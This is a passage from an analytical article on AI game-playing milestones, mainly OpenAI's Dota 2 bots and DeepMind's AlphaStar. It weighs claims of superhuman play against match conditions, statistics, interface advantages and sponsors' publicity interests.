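OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), published on the day of the Dendi match, called the bot "undefeated against many top professionals", including Sumail and Arteezy. The post five days later reported that the bot had lost a game to Pajkatt. The two posts are compatible if "undefeated" refers to matches, because the bot beat Pajkatt 2–1. The first post also named only players who had not won a game against the bot's newest version.

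Sumail's 2–1 series win is harder to reconcile with the word "undefeated", because he beat the version that OpenAI had presented as its best the day before. The word is accurate only for the newest version on each day, but most readers would have taken it to mean that no professional had won a game.

The record is still strong evidence that the bot was better. If both players had been the bot's equal, Sumail would have lost all six games only one time in 64, and Arteezy would have lost all ten only one time in 1,024. The 2–0 result that most people saw is the weakest evidence, because an equal player would lose both games a quarter of the time. Sumail could also have had some chance of winning a game, since a player who wins 30% of games loses six in a row about 12% of the time.

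Practice may have helped him win his two games, as he seems to have played the older version after losing to the newer one. The difference between the versions was probably small. Between the two players' matches, the team raised the bot's rating by about three points on TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo. In Berner and colleagues' later work, a lead of 8.3 points meant winning about 80% of games. If the scale was the same in 2017, a three-point lead would mean winning about 62%, which is too little to explain the change from 1–2 to 6–0 without some luck or learning.

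Friday's version won 60% of its games against Thursday's. In the Elo formula, a 60% score means 10^(D/400) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, where D is the lead in points, so D is 400 × log10(1.5), or about 70. That is a large gain for one day, but it was measured only against the previous version. Some of it might come from exploiting habits of that version that no human player shares, as happened with the trick of looking weak.

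OpenAI concluded that the team had improved the bot "exponentially" because its TrueSkill rating had risen in nearly a straight line for months. Ratings are logarithmic, so each equal gain multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor. On the Elo scale, a gain of 70 points multiplies the odds by 1.5, and seven such gains would turn even odds into about 17 to 1. The bot may not have improved exponentially by other measures, such as the number of last hits it made.

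### What the bot learned and what people supplied

OpenAI announced that the bot had learned from scratch by self-play, without imitation learning or tree search. This was true of the main network, which started with random weights and chose each action directly from the current state of the game, but people designed much of the system around it.

| Part of the bot | Where it came from |
|---|---|
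| Moving, attacking, timing razes and using items | Self-play |
| Knowledge of the current state | Data from the game's interface, selected by the team |
| Choice of what to buy | A few dozen item builds approved by the team |
| Creep block at the start | A separately trained model |
| Measure of success | Winning, plus smaller rewards for such things as health and last hits |
| Variety in training | Random changes to heroes' speed, health and starting level |

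The creep block is an exception to the claim about imitation. Brockman told Y Combinator that he had first trained a model to copy blocking from recordings of expert games. The model learned the movements but not their purpose, and zigzagged across the lane even with no creeps behind it. Once it was blocking reliably, a colleague improved it through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's written account mentions only the reinforcement learning.

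This probably made little difference to the results. The block lasts only for the first moments of the game, and improving it during the tournament raised the bot's TrueSkill by only one point. In June 2018 OpenAI also reported that a model for two-on-two games had learned to block with no special reward after a team member left it training while he was on holiday, so copying people was convenient but not necessary.

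The smaller rewards probably mattered more. The bot received ten observations per second, or 6,000 in a ten-minute game. A reward only for winning would have come once, at the end. Last hits can come about every six seconds, so rewarding them gave the bot feedback much sooner. The smaller rewards also steered the bot toward what experienced players consider worth doing.

OpenAI also tested a bot that received a reward only for winning or losing. It learned about ten times more slowly and reached 70 on TrueSkill, around semi-professional level, compared with 90 for the best version. But this experiment used 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors, while the main bot used 60,000 and 256. With so much less hardware, the bot might have learned much more slowly even with the same rewards. The experiment shows that self-play can produce a strong player without rewards for last hits, but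 not how much those rewards helped.

The full hardware generated about 300 years of play per day, or roughly 16 million ten-minute games. According to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*, training ran on Microsoft's cloud service at a discount that Musk had obtained by calling Microsoft's chief executive. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimization, a standard method explained in the section on five-on-five.

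The interface also gave the bot an advantage in a fight. It received positions and health as exact numbers, all at once, whereas a person has to read them from the screen and click to check some of them. In its first post, OpenAI compared the bot's actions per minute to an average player's, which is a fair answer to the suspicion that it won by clicking faster. But the bot reacted in 67 milliseconds, a figure OpenAI published ten months later. Berner and colleagues give about 250 milliseconds as typical for human vision. When both players are trying to land the last hit on the same creep, a lead of nearly a fifth of a second can decide who gets the gold.

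OpenAI acknowledged that these differences mattered most in one-on-one games, but considered the contest relatively fair because people had learned from the bot and adapted to it. That shows good players could compete with it. Repeating the matches with the bot limited to a human reaction time would have been a better test, but OpenAI reported no such experiment for the 2017 version.

The interface also lacked some information that any person can see. On Monday the bot couldn't tell when its opponent was teleporting away, because nobody had added that yet. The team also learned from the bot about a game mechanic that none of them had known. Sumail noticed that the bot cast razes from where he couldn't see it, which kept him from gaining wand charges.

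### The public trial

OpenAI also let visitors to the tournament play the bot on about 50 computers. The visitors played more than 1,000 games and tried to win by any means. OpenAI didn't publish how many they won, but it described three methods that worked.

The oddest tactic was to ignore the bot. Each side's creeps appear behind the towers in its half of the lane. A player could walk round to where the bot's creeps appeared and get them to chase him. He repeated this with each new group until dozens of creeps were following him around the map. With no creeps to stop them, the player's own creeps slowly destroyed the bot's tower.

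This method would have been difficult to discover in self-play. A copy that wandered behind enemy towers would immediately lose gold and experience, and would be rewarded only if it repeated the manoeuvre for several minutes. The extra rewards for last hits probably made the discovery even less likely, because they favoured staying in the lane. Because no copy used the method, the bot never had to learn to go back and protect its creeps.

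Another method used two cheap items, the Orb of Venom, which slows an enemy, and Wind Lace, which makes its owner faster. A player who bought both could outrun the bot at level 1, kill it early, and use that advantage to get the second kill. The bot had probably never faced this combination, because in training both sides bought items from the approved list. OpenAI expected a fix similar to the one for Pajkatt's wand.

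The last method took skill. Several players with 6,000 to 7,000 MMR killed the bot at level 1 by landing three to five razes in a short time. This was barely an exploit, because a person standing in the same places would have died too. OpenAI didn't explain why the bot was vulnerable. Perhaps the copies of itself that it trained against rarely opened with such an attack, so it had little practice at avoiding one.

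Sutskever had already written in his July email that people could exploit the bot "by playing weirdly", and that every day of training made this harder. Sidor said later that the team had expected the public to find more such methods. In one-on-one games they could fix each one as it appeared, but in the full game, surprising the other team is a normal part of good play.

Some players improved without tricks. Brockman and Sidor said in November that one professional had reached a win rate of 20% or 30% after hundreds of games, and Sidor thought the player had become "essentially as good as the bot" at its own style. That win rate doesn't support Sidor's view, since it corresponds to a deficit of 150 to 240 Elo points. But it does show that a person could close much of the gap with far more practice than Arteezy or Sumail had before their matches.

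Dozens of professionals used the bot for training in the following months. Blitz said it had changed how people thought about one-on-one games, because everyone had to adapt to its faster style. An early sign of this came during the tournament, when the semi-professional tester played Arteezy. The tester was behind throughout the game but won a fight with a strategy the bot had often used against him. Arteezy remembered only one other player trying it on him.

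### Self-play, compute and the word "superhuman"

In its second post, OpenAI claimed that self-play can take a system from far below human level to superhuman, "given sufficient compute". The bot did start far below human level. In May, a player from the bottom 15% was improving faster than the bot, and three months later the bot beat Sumail.

The claim about compute is harder to assess because other things changed along with the hardware. In June each experiment used more than 1,000 cores, and the final system used 60,000. Over the same period, the team added information to the bot's input, changed the training games and improved the algorithm, and OpenAI credited all of these for the rising TrueSkill. To separate the effects, someone would have had to train the same program with different amounts of compute and test each version against people.

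The loss to Pajkatt also shows that some failures had nothing to do with compute. Self-play can teach a program only about situations that its training games allow, so no amount of training would have prepared the bot for an early wand while the approved list ruled it out. Extra compute did solve the problem with Wednesday's version, because the copies could discover the answer by themselves.

The bot was probably superhuman in Shadow Fiend games against professionals who played normally and had little time to study it. Its results against Arteezy and Sumail are hard to explain otherwise. But it was not reliably better than everyone under the one-on-one rules, since weaker players could beat it once they knew how. The 2022 version of KataGo was also very strong in normal play but beatable by weaker players who knew its flaw. Finding that flaw took a program trained for the purpose, while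 a crowd of Dota players found three ways to beat OpenAI's bot in about 1,000 games.

Brockman was more cautious on the night of the Dendi match, calling the bot "a general learning system which is still limited in a number of ways", according to Inverse. The method was general in that the same training program could be used for another game, but the trained bot could play only one hero, in one lane, against the same hero.

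### Musk's comparison with chess and Go

Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, announced the result on Twitter as the first defeat of the world's best players in competitive e-sports. He added, "Vastly more complex than traditional board games like chess & Go." In *This Elon Musk-Backed Startup Just Used AI to Defeat a Pro Gamer*, Morris (2017) largely accepted the comparison but noted that the one-on-one format removed some of the complexity.

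The figures OpenAI published in 2018 for the full game seem to support Musk. The one-on-one column below is partly an estimate, based on ten observations per second and the size of the data the bot received.

| | Chess | Go | Full Dota 2 | One-on-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a game | Up to about 40 | Up to about 150 | 20,000 | About 6,000 in ten minutes |
| Legal options at each decision | 35 | 250 | About 1,000 | Not published |
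| Values describing the position | 70 | 400 | 20,000 | About 1,800 |

The bot's description of a one-on-one position was about an eleventh the size of the one OpenAI later used for the full game. OpenAI called one-on-one the "much-simpler" variant. Musk's words reasonably describe the five-on-five game that most people mean by Dota 2, but the bot had not played that version.

These counts make even the one-on-one game look more complex than Go, which is a reason to distrust them. Walking a hero across the lane for three seconds counts as 30 decisions, though a player would consider it one. Most of the alternatives at each step, such as walking to a point slightly further left, lead to almost the same result. In chess and Go, where one misplaced piece or stone can lose the game, the best programs rely on search, but OpenAI's bot beat professionals without using search.

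Real-time play and hidden information make Dota 2 hard in ways that chess and Go are not, but real-time play also favours a machine that reacts in 67 milliseconds. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* argued similarly that week that Shadow Fiend depends on the precise timing and placement of attacks, at which bots naturally excel.

Musk's claim to be first also needs a qualification. A bot for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee had already beaten several professionals, though only with one character on one stage. Musk can still be right if he meant the very best players in a major e-sport, but the Dota 2 bot played under similarly narrow conditions.

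### Was it a new method?

The comparison with the Smash Bros. bot comes from *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, which the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan wrote within days of the Dendi match, when OpenAI had published almost no details. He called the result awesome, but answered only "maybe" when he asked whether it was a step forward for machine learning.

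Irpan reasoned that a game program can be impressive because it wins or because winning required a new technique. He thought AlphaGo was impressive for both reasons, since nobody had combined its techniques in that way before. The one-on-one bot had an easier task because it needed to learn only one hero and the same network could play both sides. Irpan suspected that OpenAI had taken an existing reinforcement learning algorithm and worked hard to make it run at scale.

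Irpan also guessed that the bot would read the game through Valve's interface, receive partial rewards for things like gold or health, and use proximal policy optimization. Later disclosures confirmed all three guesses. When Y Combinator asked how much of the work had been machine-learning science, Sidor estimated perhaps a few person-weeks and said the rest was engineering. Irpan was therefore right that the method was probably not new.

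The implications for the full game were less clear. In 2017 Irpan thought that current approaches couldn't solve Dota 2 and that long-term planning would require new ideas. When OpenAI's five-on-five system began beating amateur teams in June 2018, Irpan (2018) was surprised that the same basic algorithm could handle such long games. He had previously credited hardware and better methods about equally for progress in AI, but now attributed 60% to hardware and 40% to methods.

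Irpan (2019) concluded that once a program reaches semi-professional level, reaching professional level mostly takes more training and steady improvement. One of his examples was the one-on-one bot, which barely beat a semi-professional on 8 July and was beating professionals by 7 August, with no new learning algorithm in between.

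## Dota 2 five-on-five: OpenAI Five, 2018–2019

OpenAI next took on the five-on-five game that professional teams play. In April 2019 its new system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 in a match that allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The system used the same learning algorithm as the 2017 bot, with nearly 100 times as much compute.

### What the full game adds

A full game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game. In the games against OG, Berner and colleagues counted an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions per decision, depending on the hero. OpenAI's earlier figure of about 1,000 left out continuous choices, such as exactly where to aim.

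Rewards also arrive much later. A team that groups up to attack a tower gives up gold now for control of the map later. Training programs usually discount future rewards, so each step of delay makes a reward count slightly less. OpenAI (2018) raised the discount factor during training from 0.998 per decision to 0.9997. A reward ten minutes away, or 4,500 decisions, counts for about 1/8,000 of its value at the lower setting (0.998^4500) and about a quarter at the higher one.

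Teamwork makes it even harder to tell which action led to a good result, since any of the five heroes may have caused it. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected games this long to need new methods, such as programs in which one part sets goals for another.

### How the system learned

Each hero was controlled by its own copy of a recurrent neural network, a type that carries a memory from one step to the next. Memory matters because an enemy who walks out of sight is still on the map. The five copies had the same 159 million weights but separate memories, and one input identified the hero each copy controlled. The copies couldn't send each other messages, although the final version pooled part of their processed observations.

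As in 2017, the system earned small rewards for things that good players value, such as gold and destroyed towers. A setting called team spirit, written τ, controlled how far the heroes shared them:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average

If one hero earns 5 points and the other four earn nothing, the average is 1. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 and each teammate receives 0.3. With τ = 1, all five receive 1. OpenAI started with a low τ, which gave each hero clearer feedback while it learned to fight, and then raised it to 1 so the heroes would learn to play for the team.

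The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the network had predicted and less likely if they turned out worse. The difference between the result and the prediction is called the advantage, A. A large change based on one batch of games can ruin a good player, so the algorithm limits how much it can gain from changing any one probability. It adjusts the weights to maximise the average of

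min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

Here r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" replaces any value below 0.8 with 0.8 and any value above 1.2 with 1.2. If the advantage A is 2 and the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.15, then r = 1.5 and the result is min(3.0, 2.4) = 2.4. A rise to 0.12 gives the same result, so raising the probability further doesn't increase it. If A is negative, lowering the probability from 0.10 increases the result only until the probability reaches 0.08.

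The network played its latest version in 80% of training games and past versions in the other 20%. This made it less likely to forget how to beat older strategies. The program more often chose past versions that could still win than those it beat easily.

OpenAI also varied the training games, as it had in 2017. For example, it gave Roshan, a powerful monster, a random amount of health in each game, so he was sometimes easy to kill. Teams can kill Roshan for a valuable prize, but early versions always lost to him and learned to stay away, so they never discovered that a stronger team could win.

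### Surgery

Training took so long that Valve released new versions of Dota 2 while it was under way. OpenAI also kept adding inputs, actions and items. Each time, the team altered the existing network instead of starting again, a process they called surgery.

Adding an input was the simplest case. Suppose part of the network multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2 to get 6. If the team adds a second input of 7 with a weight of zero, the result is 2 × 3 + 0 × 7, which is still 6, so the network plays exactly as before. Training can then change the new weight if the input proves useful.

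In August 2018 the team doubled the network's memory, which raised the number of weights from 44 million to 157 million. The team set the new weights to random values small enough not to weaken the program noticeably. If they had all been zero, the new units would have stayed identical.

The team had to introduce new actions gradually. When it suddenly gave the network control of buyback, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero at once, the network used buyback badly. The network then began adapting the rest of its strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. The team got better results by introducing such changes in a small share of training games and slowly increasing that share.

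OpenAI performed more than 20 surgeries in ten months, and moved to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before playing OG. Surgery saved years of restarts but produced a weaker player than training from scratch did. After the match, the team trained a fresh network, called Rerun, using the final design from the start. In two months, with about a fifth of the compute, Rerun reached a win rate of over 98% against the version of OpenAI Five that had been trained with surgery.

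| | One-on-one bot, August 2017 | OpenAI Five, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of final training run | About two weeks | 180 days, spread over ten months |
| Play generated per day | About 300 years | About 250 years |
| Batch size | 8.4 million observations | 1 to 3 million time steps, each with five heroes' observations |
| Compute | 8 petaflop/s-days | 770 petaflop/s-days |

A petaflop/s-day is a day of calculation at 10^15 operations per second. The figure for OpenAI Five covers only adjusting the weights, which was about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went to playing the training games.

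### From amateurs to The International

In May 2018 OpenAI Five won one of two games against a team of OpenAI employees who were slightly below-average Dota players. By June it was beating them easily. It also won two of its first three games against an amateur team around the 93rd percentile, and did the same against a semi-professional team around the 99th. The former professional Blitz judged it only average at last hits, unlike the one-on-one bot, and was more impressed by its teamwork.

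The table gives its later matches against strong teams, as listed by Berner and colleagues.

| Date | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Length of games, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Blitz and four other strong players | 2 | 1 | 22, 25; loss 36 |
| 9 August 2018, private | Team Secret | 1 | 2 | 17; losses 49, 39 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 | Loss 52 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese star players | 0 | 1 | Loss 46 |
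| 5 October 2018, private | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 | 49, 48, 32 |
| 16 January 2019, private | SG Esports | 4 | 0 | 24, 25, 28, 26 |
| 1 February 2019, private | Alliance | 3 | 0 | 17, 32, 28 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 | 38, 21 |

In August 2018, every OpenAI Five win took 25 minutes or less and every loss took more than 35. Early versions sought big team fights from the start of the game. They won quickly if the fights went well but fell far behind if opponents avoided fighting. The long wins over Team Lithium suggest that two more months of training had largely fixed this weakness.

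On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five played three games against a team of five humans, four of whom had played professionally. It chose its own heroes in the first two games and won both. For the third, the audience deliberately gave it a bad line-up. According to OpenAI (2018), the network estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began, and it lost.

At The International later that month, OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team ranked in the world's top 18, and to a group of Chinese star players. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) describes both teams trapping the bots in situations they couldn't escape.

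These games also used a different rule for couriers, the units that carry items from the shop to the heroes. Previously, each bot had its own courier, which enemies couldn't kill, and a steady supply of healing items let the bot attack almost without pause. At The International, each team had a single courier that could die, as in ordinary Dota, and the bots had trained under this rule for only six days.

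OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) nevertheless denied that this change had caused the losses. The private games against Team Secret support that view, because the bots lost two of three even with their extra couriers. Stronger opponents are enough to explain the losses.

### The match against OG

OG had won The International in August 2018, but Irpan noted that one ranking placed them only 11th in the world by April 2019. Both teams drafted from the 17 heroes. The pool was small enough for OpenAI to calculate the network's estimated chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible pairings of line-ups, then choose heroes by minimax. After OG's first pick in the first game, the bots' estimated chance of winning rose from 53% to 65%. The estimate is based on both sides playing like the bots, so OG's pick may have been better for human players than the figure suggests.

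The first game was close for a while. The bots lost three heroes in quick succession after about five minutes, but killed three of OG's at 18 minutes and won 20 minutes later. They won the second game in 21 minutes.

Like the 2–0 win over Dendi in 2017, this result is weak evidence on its own. The 12 straight wins over four professional teams from October to April are much stronger evidence. An evenly matched team would win 12 in a row about once in 4,096 attempts. However, ten of the games were private, and in two of those, against SG Esports, both sides played the same heroes.

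None of the teams had much chance to learn how the bots played. The OG player N0tail said afterwards that his team would certainly win at least one game in five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. He thought the bots had exploitable flaws in how they handled vision.

### The public trial

OpenAI tested this possibility almost immediately by letting anyone play against OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019. It knew that visitors had found ways to beat the 2017 bot within days. The network didn't learn during the trial, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a strategy that worked once could work again.

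The bots played 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some of them straight after the draft. Without them, the win rate is still 99.0%. Larger totals for the trial include another 35,466 games in which people played alongside the bots (Packt Hub, 2019).

Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. GamesBeat reports that three teams won three in a row and one team won ten in a row. Ten straight wins are very unlikely to be luck, so that team had probably found a reliable strategy. The players who beat the bots averaged an MMR of about 6,500, far above an ordinary player's, which suggests that winning took skill as well as a good trick.

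OpenAI Five was therefore much harder to exploit than the 2017 bot. Under these rules, it was probably superhuman against professionals playing it for the first time, but the ten-game streak makes it doubtful that that fixed version would have kept beating the best teams for long.

### Which restrictions remained

| Condition | June 2018 | 5 August 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroes | The same five for both teams | Pool of 18 | Pool of 17 |
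| Roshan, invisibility, and wards (items that reveal part of the map) | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Couriers | Five per team, which could not die | Five per team, which could not die | One per team, which could die |
| Bottle and Divine Rapier (items) | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |
| Controlling several units at once | Excluded | Excluded | Four items or power-ups excluded |
| Average reaction time | 80 ms | 200 ms | 217 ms |

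Inverse complained in June 2018 that OpenAI had "dumbed down" the rules. The criticism was fair, because the game left out wards and Roshan, which OpenAI itself called central to professional play. By April 2019, the main difference from ordinary Dota was the number of heroes available.

The slower reactions removed much of the one-on-one bot's advantage. OpenAI saw no change in how the bots played when it raised the delay from 80 to 200 milliseconds, which suggests that they didn't depend on speed. Like the 2017 bot, the bots read exact values directly from the game, about 16,000 at every step. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports OpenAI's explanation that working from screen images would have needed thousands more graphics processors.

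Hand-written rules still chose which items to buy, which abilities to improve and where to send the courier. These rules probably held the bots back, since the bots couldn't adjust their purchases to an unusual opponent.

### Was scale enough?

OpenAI (2019) concluded that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". The best evidence is that an agent trained with proximal policy optimization, without tree search or a separate planner, learned to win 45-minute games. OpenAI attributed the agent's improvement between The International and the OG match mainly to eight times as much training compute. The later agent won 99.9% of games against the earlier one, but they played on a version of Dota 2 that the earlier agent had never trained on.

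Planning over long periods also improved without a new algorithm. Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled network with longer time horizons, and it got stronger up to the longest horizon they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

The team also improved the program's design as it added compute. Rerun beat OpenAI Five with a fifth of the compute because it started with a design that the team had spent ten months improving. In small experiments, eight times as much hardware made early training only about 2.5 times as fast, and training on data a few minutes out of date slowed it significantly. Much of the team's work went into making large-scale training effective at all. The evidence supports the view that Dota 2 at this level required no new learning algorithm, but it does not show that adding computers to the 2017 program would have been enough.

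### Was it still Dota 2?

OpenAI acknowledged in June 2018 that its restricted set of heroes made the game "very different" from Dota at the highest level. A pool of 117 heroes allows about 2 × 10^16 pairings of line-ups, over four billion times as many as a pool of 17. With the larger pool, the bots would have had to learn many more abilities and combinations. They would also have needed a new drafting method, because checking every pairing would no longer be practical. The restriction also meant that professionals could not use most of what they knew about heroes outside the pool.

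Berner and colleagues thought a larger pool of heroes would be a modest obstacle. In their experiment, early training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But they measured this by testing every network with the same five heroes, so they didn't measure how well the network trained on 80 played the other 75.

After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training the bots with up to 25 heroes. The bots reached only about 5,000 MMR with the new heroes, around the 95th percentile, and weren't improving fast enough to reach professional level by April. OpenAI suspected that the network was too small, that the new heroes needed better-matched opponents, or that the bots needed more training time, but it hadn't tested these explanations when it retired OpenAI Five from competition.

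No program is known to have beaten a top professional team at Dota 2 with every hero and item allowed. However, no laboratory is known to have made another attempt on OpenAI's scale, so the lack of a win is weak evidence that current methods can't win the full game.

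## How the matches were set up and reported

The limit of 17 heroes was one of many conditions that builders set for their own machines' matches. The table compares eight matches on the conditions that most affect what a win can show.

| Match | Who set the terms | Games | Could the human study the machine first? | What the machine received | Changed during the match? | Could others play it afterwards? |
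|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinook–Tinsley, 1992 | Both sides, by contract | 39 | 14 exhibition games in 1990 | Whole board | Unclear | Yes, leading players until 1996 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | IBM, with Kasparov's agreement | 6 | No recent games by the full machine | Whole board | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo–Lee, 2016 | DeepMind | 5 | Only games by a version five months older | Whole board | No change reported | No, but a successor played professionals online |
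| Libratus, 2017 | Carnegie Mellon | 120,000 hands | Only during the match | Its own cards, shared cards and bets | Yes, nightly | Unclear |
| OpenAI's one-on-one bot, 2017 | OpenAI and Valve | 30 | No | Exact values for everything visible | Yes, between days | Yes, over 1,000 games |
| AlphaStar, 2018–2019 | DeepMind | 11 | No published games | Exact values for the visible map, with a camera limit in the last game | Yes, a different agent each game | Yes, a later version |
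| OpenAI Five–OG, 2019 | OpenAI | 2 | Very little | Exact values for everything visible | No change reported | Yes, 7,257 games |
| Ataraxos–Niemeijer, 2025 | The program's builders | 20 | Over three weeks of play | Its own pieces and the positions of enemy pieces | No | Yes, 40 demonstration games |

When builders change a program between games, the match tests the program and its builders together. Only Niemeijer had weeks to probe a program that stayed the same, so his heavy loss is stronger evidence of the program's skill than the results of most matches of that length. Public trials also give people a chance to find a program's weaknesses. Visitors found three ways to beat the 2017 Dota 2 bot within days, but nobody had the chance to look for such weaknesses in Deep Blue.

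Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways a contest can be unequal. The two sides may differ in what they perceive, what actions they can take, how much they have played, what knowledge others have given them, how much they can compute, how emotions affect them, and how much they know about the world. The last difference favours people, who can guess that a coin is worth collecting and a fire is worth avoiding. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human.

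However, a match can be informative without being fair in every respect. AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones, but a robot arm wouldn't have made it a better Go player. An inequality matters when it offers another explanation for the win. Faster reactions, for example, seriously weaken the claim that a program makes better decisions.

### AlphaStar's eleven games

DeepMind faced this problem with StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races with different units, and a "fog of war" hides any enemy units that a player's own units can't see. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games, then improved it through reinforcement learning in a league of programs that played one another.

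In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind kept the results private until 24 January 2019, when it announced them in a live broadcast. During the broadcast, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar with a more limited view.

Ten straight wins are unlikely to be luck, but every game used the same map, and both sides always played Protoss, even though TLO specialised in another race. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) still described the match with MaNa as "without any game restrictions".

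AlphaStar's first advantage was that, in its ten wins, it received details of every visible unit on the map at once, while a person sees one part of the map in detail and has to move a camera to see another. DeepMind replied that the program switched its attention between areas about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. That figure describes where AlphaStar acted, but it could still detect an attack anywhere on the map without moving a camera.

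The argument about speed was harder to settle. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. But short bursts may barely change an average. A program that performs 200 actions a minute for nine and a half minutes and 500 a minute for another half-minute averages 215. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's, and that TLO's figure was high partly because he used rapid-fire keys.

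Korzekwa (2019) examined the recordings in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* and found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar acted at a lower rate than MaNa, both on average and in each player's fastest five seconds. But MaNa's peak came early in the game, when he was switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar's came in a battle, when each action moved a unit or aimed an attack.

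In 15 other games between professionals, players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in each of its five wins over MaNa. Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat and said he was no expert, but the gap is large. He thought AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he found the question harder to answer than many critics did.

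DeepMind claimed that better decisions, not speed, explained the wins. Its evidence was that a version with a camera limit had become almost as strong as the unrestricted one on an internal rating scale. This evidence was weak because the ratings came from games between programs and the comparison didn't test the effect of speed.

MaNa then beat the camera version by repeatedly exploiting its failure to manage its units sensibly. This doesn't prove that the wider view decided the earlier games. The new version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat him. According to Korzekwa, versions with about that much training lost 94% of their games against those versions. The earlier versions might have had the same flaw, but MaNa faced a different one in each game, so he had little chance to find a weakness and use it again.

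### The tighter rules of October 2019

DeepMind addressed many of the complaints in its next test. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that had to move a camera and could perform at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. That is 264 a minute, although the game counts actions differently. It also played all three races on four maps. Some programs in its training league were there only to find weaknesses in the main ones.

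AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts on StarCraft II's European server, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment. The final version won 61 of 90 games. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put it in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, or about the top 135.

AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's at 6,334. In the game's rating model, the stronger player wins with a probability of roughly Φ(D/568), where D is the rating difference and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TLO would therefore have about a 54% chance of beating the Protoss version and an 81% chance of beating the Zerg one. AlphaStar had beaten him 5–0 in December, but under the new rules it was probably weaker than he was, and certainly not superhuman.

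The lower standing doesn't show which advantage had mattered most, because DeepMind changed the races, maps, training and limits together. Separate experiments give some indication. In one, the camera limit reduced an early version's win rate against the game's strongest standard computer opponent from 96% to 87%. In another, removing the limit on actions made the trained program weaker, possibly because it spent its training on small battles instead of learning different strategies. That result reveals little about how much the bursts had helped against MaNa.

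Some doubts about fairness remained. TLO vouched for the new limits, but by then he was on DeepMind's team and a co-author of the paper. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* pointed out that people waste many actions by repeating commands, so a cap based on human totals still favours a program that wastes none. The anonymous games also didn't test whether someone could learn to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

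Reports of the first matches had been much simpler. Stokel-Walker (2019), in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*, quoted DeepMind's announcement from a broadcast that more than 55,000 people watched. Some critics exaggerated too, as when *Take that humans* claimed that the January version could perform any number of actions per minute. DeepMind had limited its speed, but too loosely.

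### The sponsors' interests

The companies that paid for these machines wanted publicity as well as knowledge. Days after the Dota 2 bot beat Dendi, The Conversation explained that competitive video games attracted large firms because they offered an easy measure of performance that interested the public. OpenAI also used its announcement to recruit staff. *Take that humans* reports that people credit Google's AlphaGo with leading many countries to invest more in AI.

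IBM had the clearest reason not to play again after Deep Blue won in 1997, because a rematch would have put the publicity from that win at risk. Ensmenger (2011) reports in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that the company spent millions of dollars on Deep Blue and that the 1997 match offered $700,000 to the winner and $400,000 to the loser.

Suppose a sponsor's machine and the champion are equally good, and no match can end in a tie. If the sponsor can arrange one rematch after a loss and stop after a win, it has a 75% chance of finishing with a win. IBM lost in 1996, won the rematch in 1997 and then stopped, though it also improved the machine between the matches.

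A sponsor can also choose which results to announce. DeepMind could have kept quiet about its private games if AlphaStar had lost them. But it let MaNa play live and released recordings of all 11 games, which made Korzekwa's analysis possible. The Dota 2 event went further by offering prizes to the first 50 visitors who beat the bot. Visitors claimed all 50, according to The Conversation. A sponsor with a stake in the result can still produce good evidence if outsiders can inspect the games or play the machine themselves.

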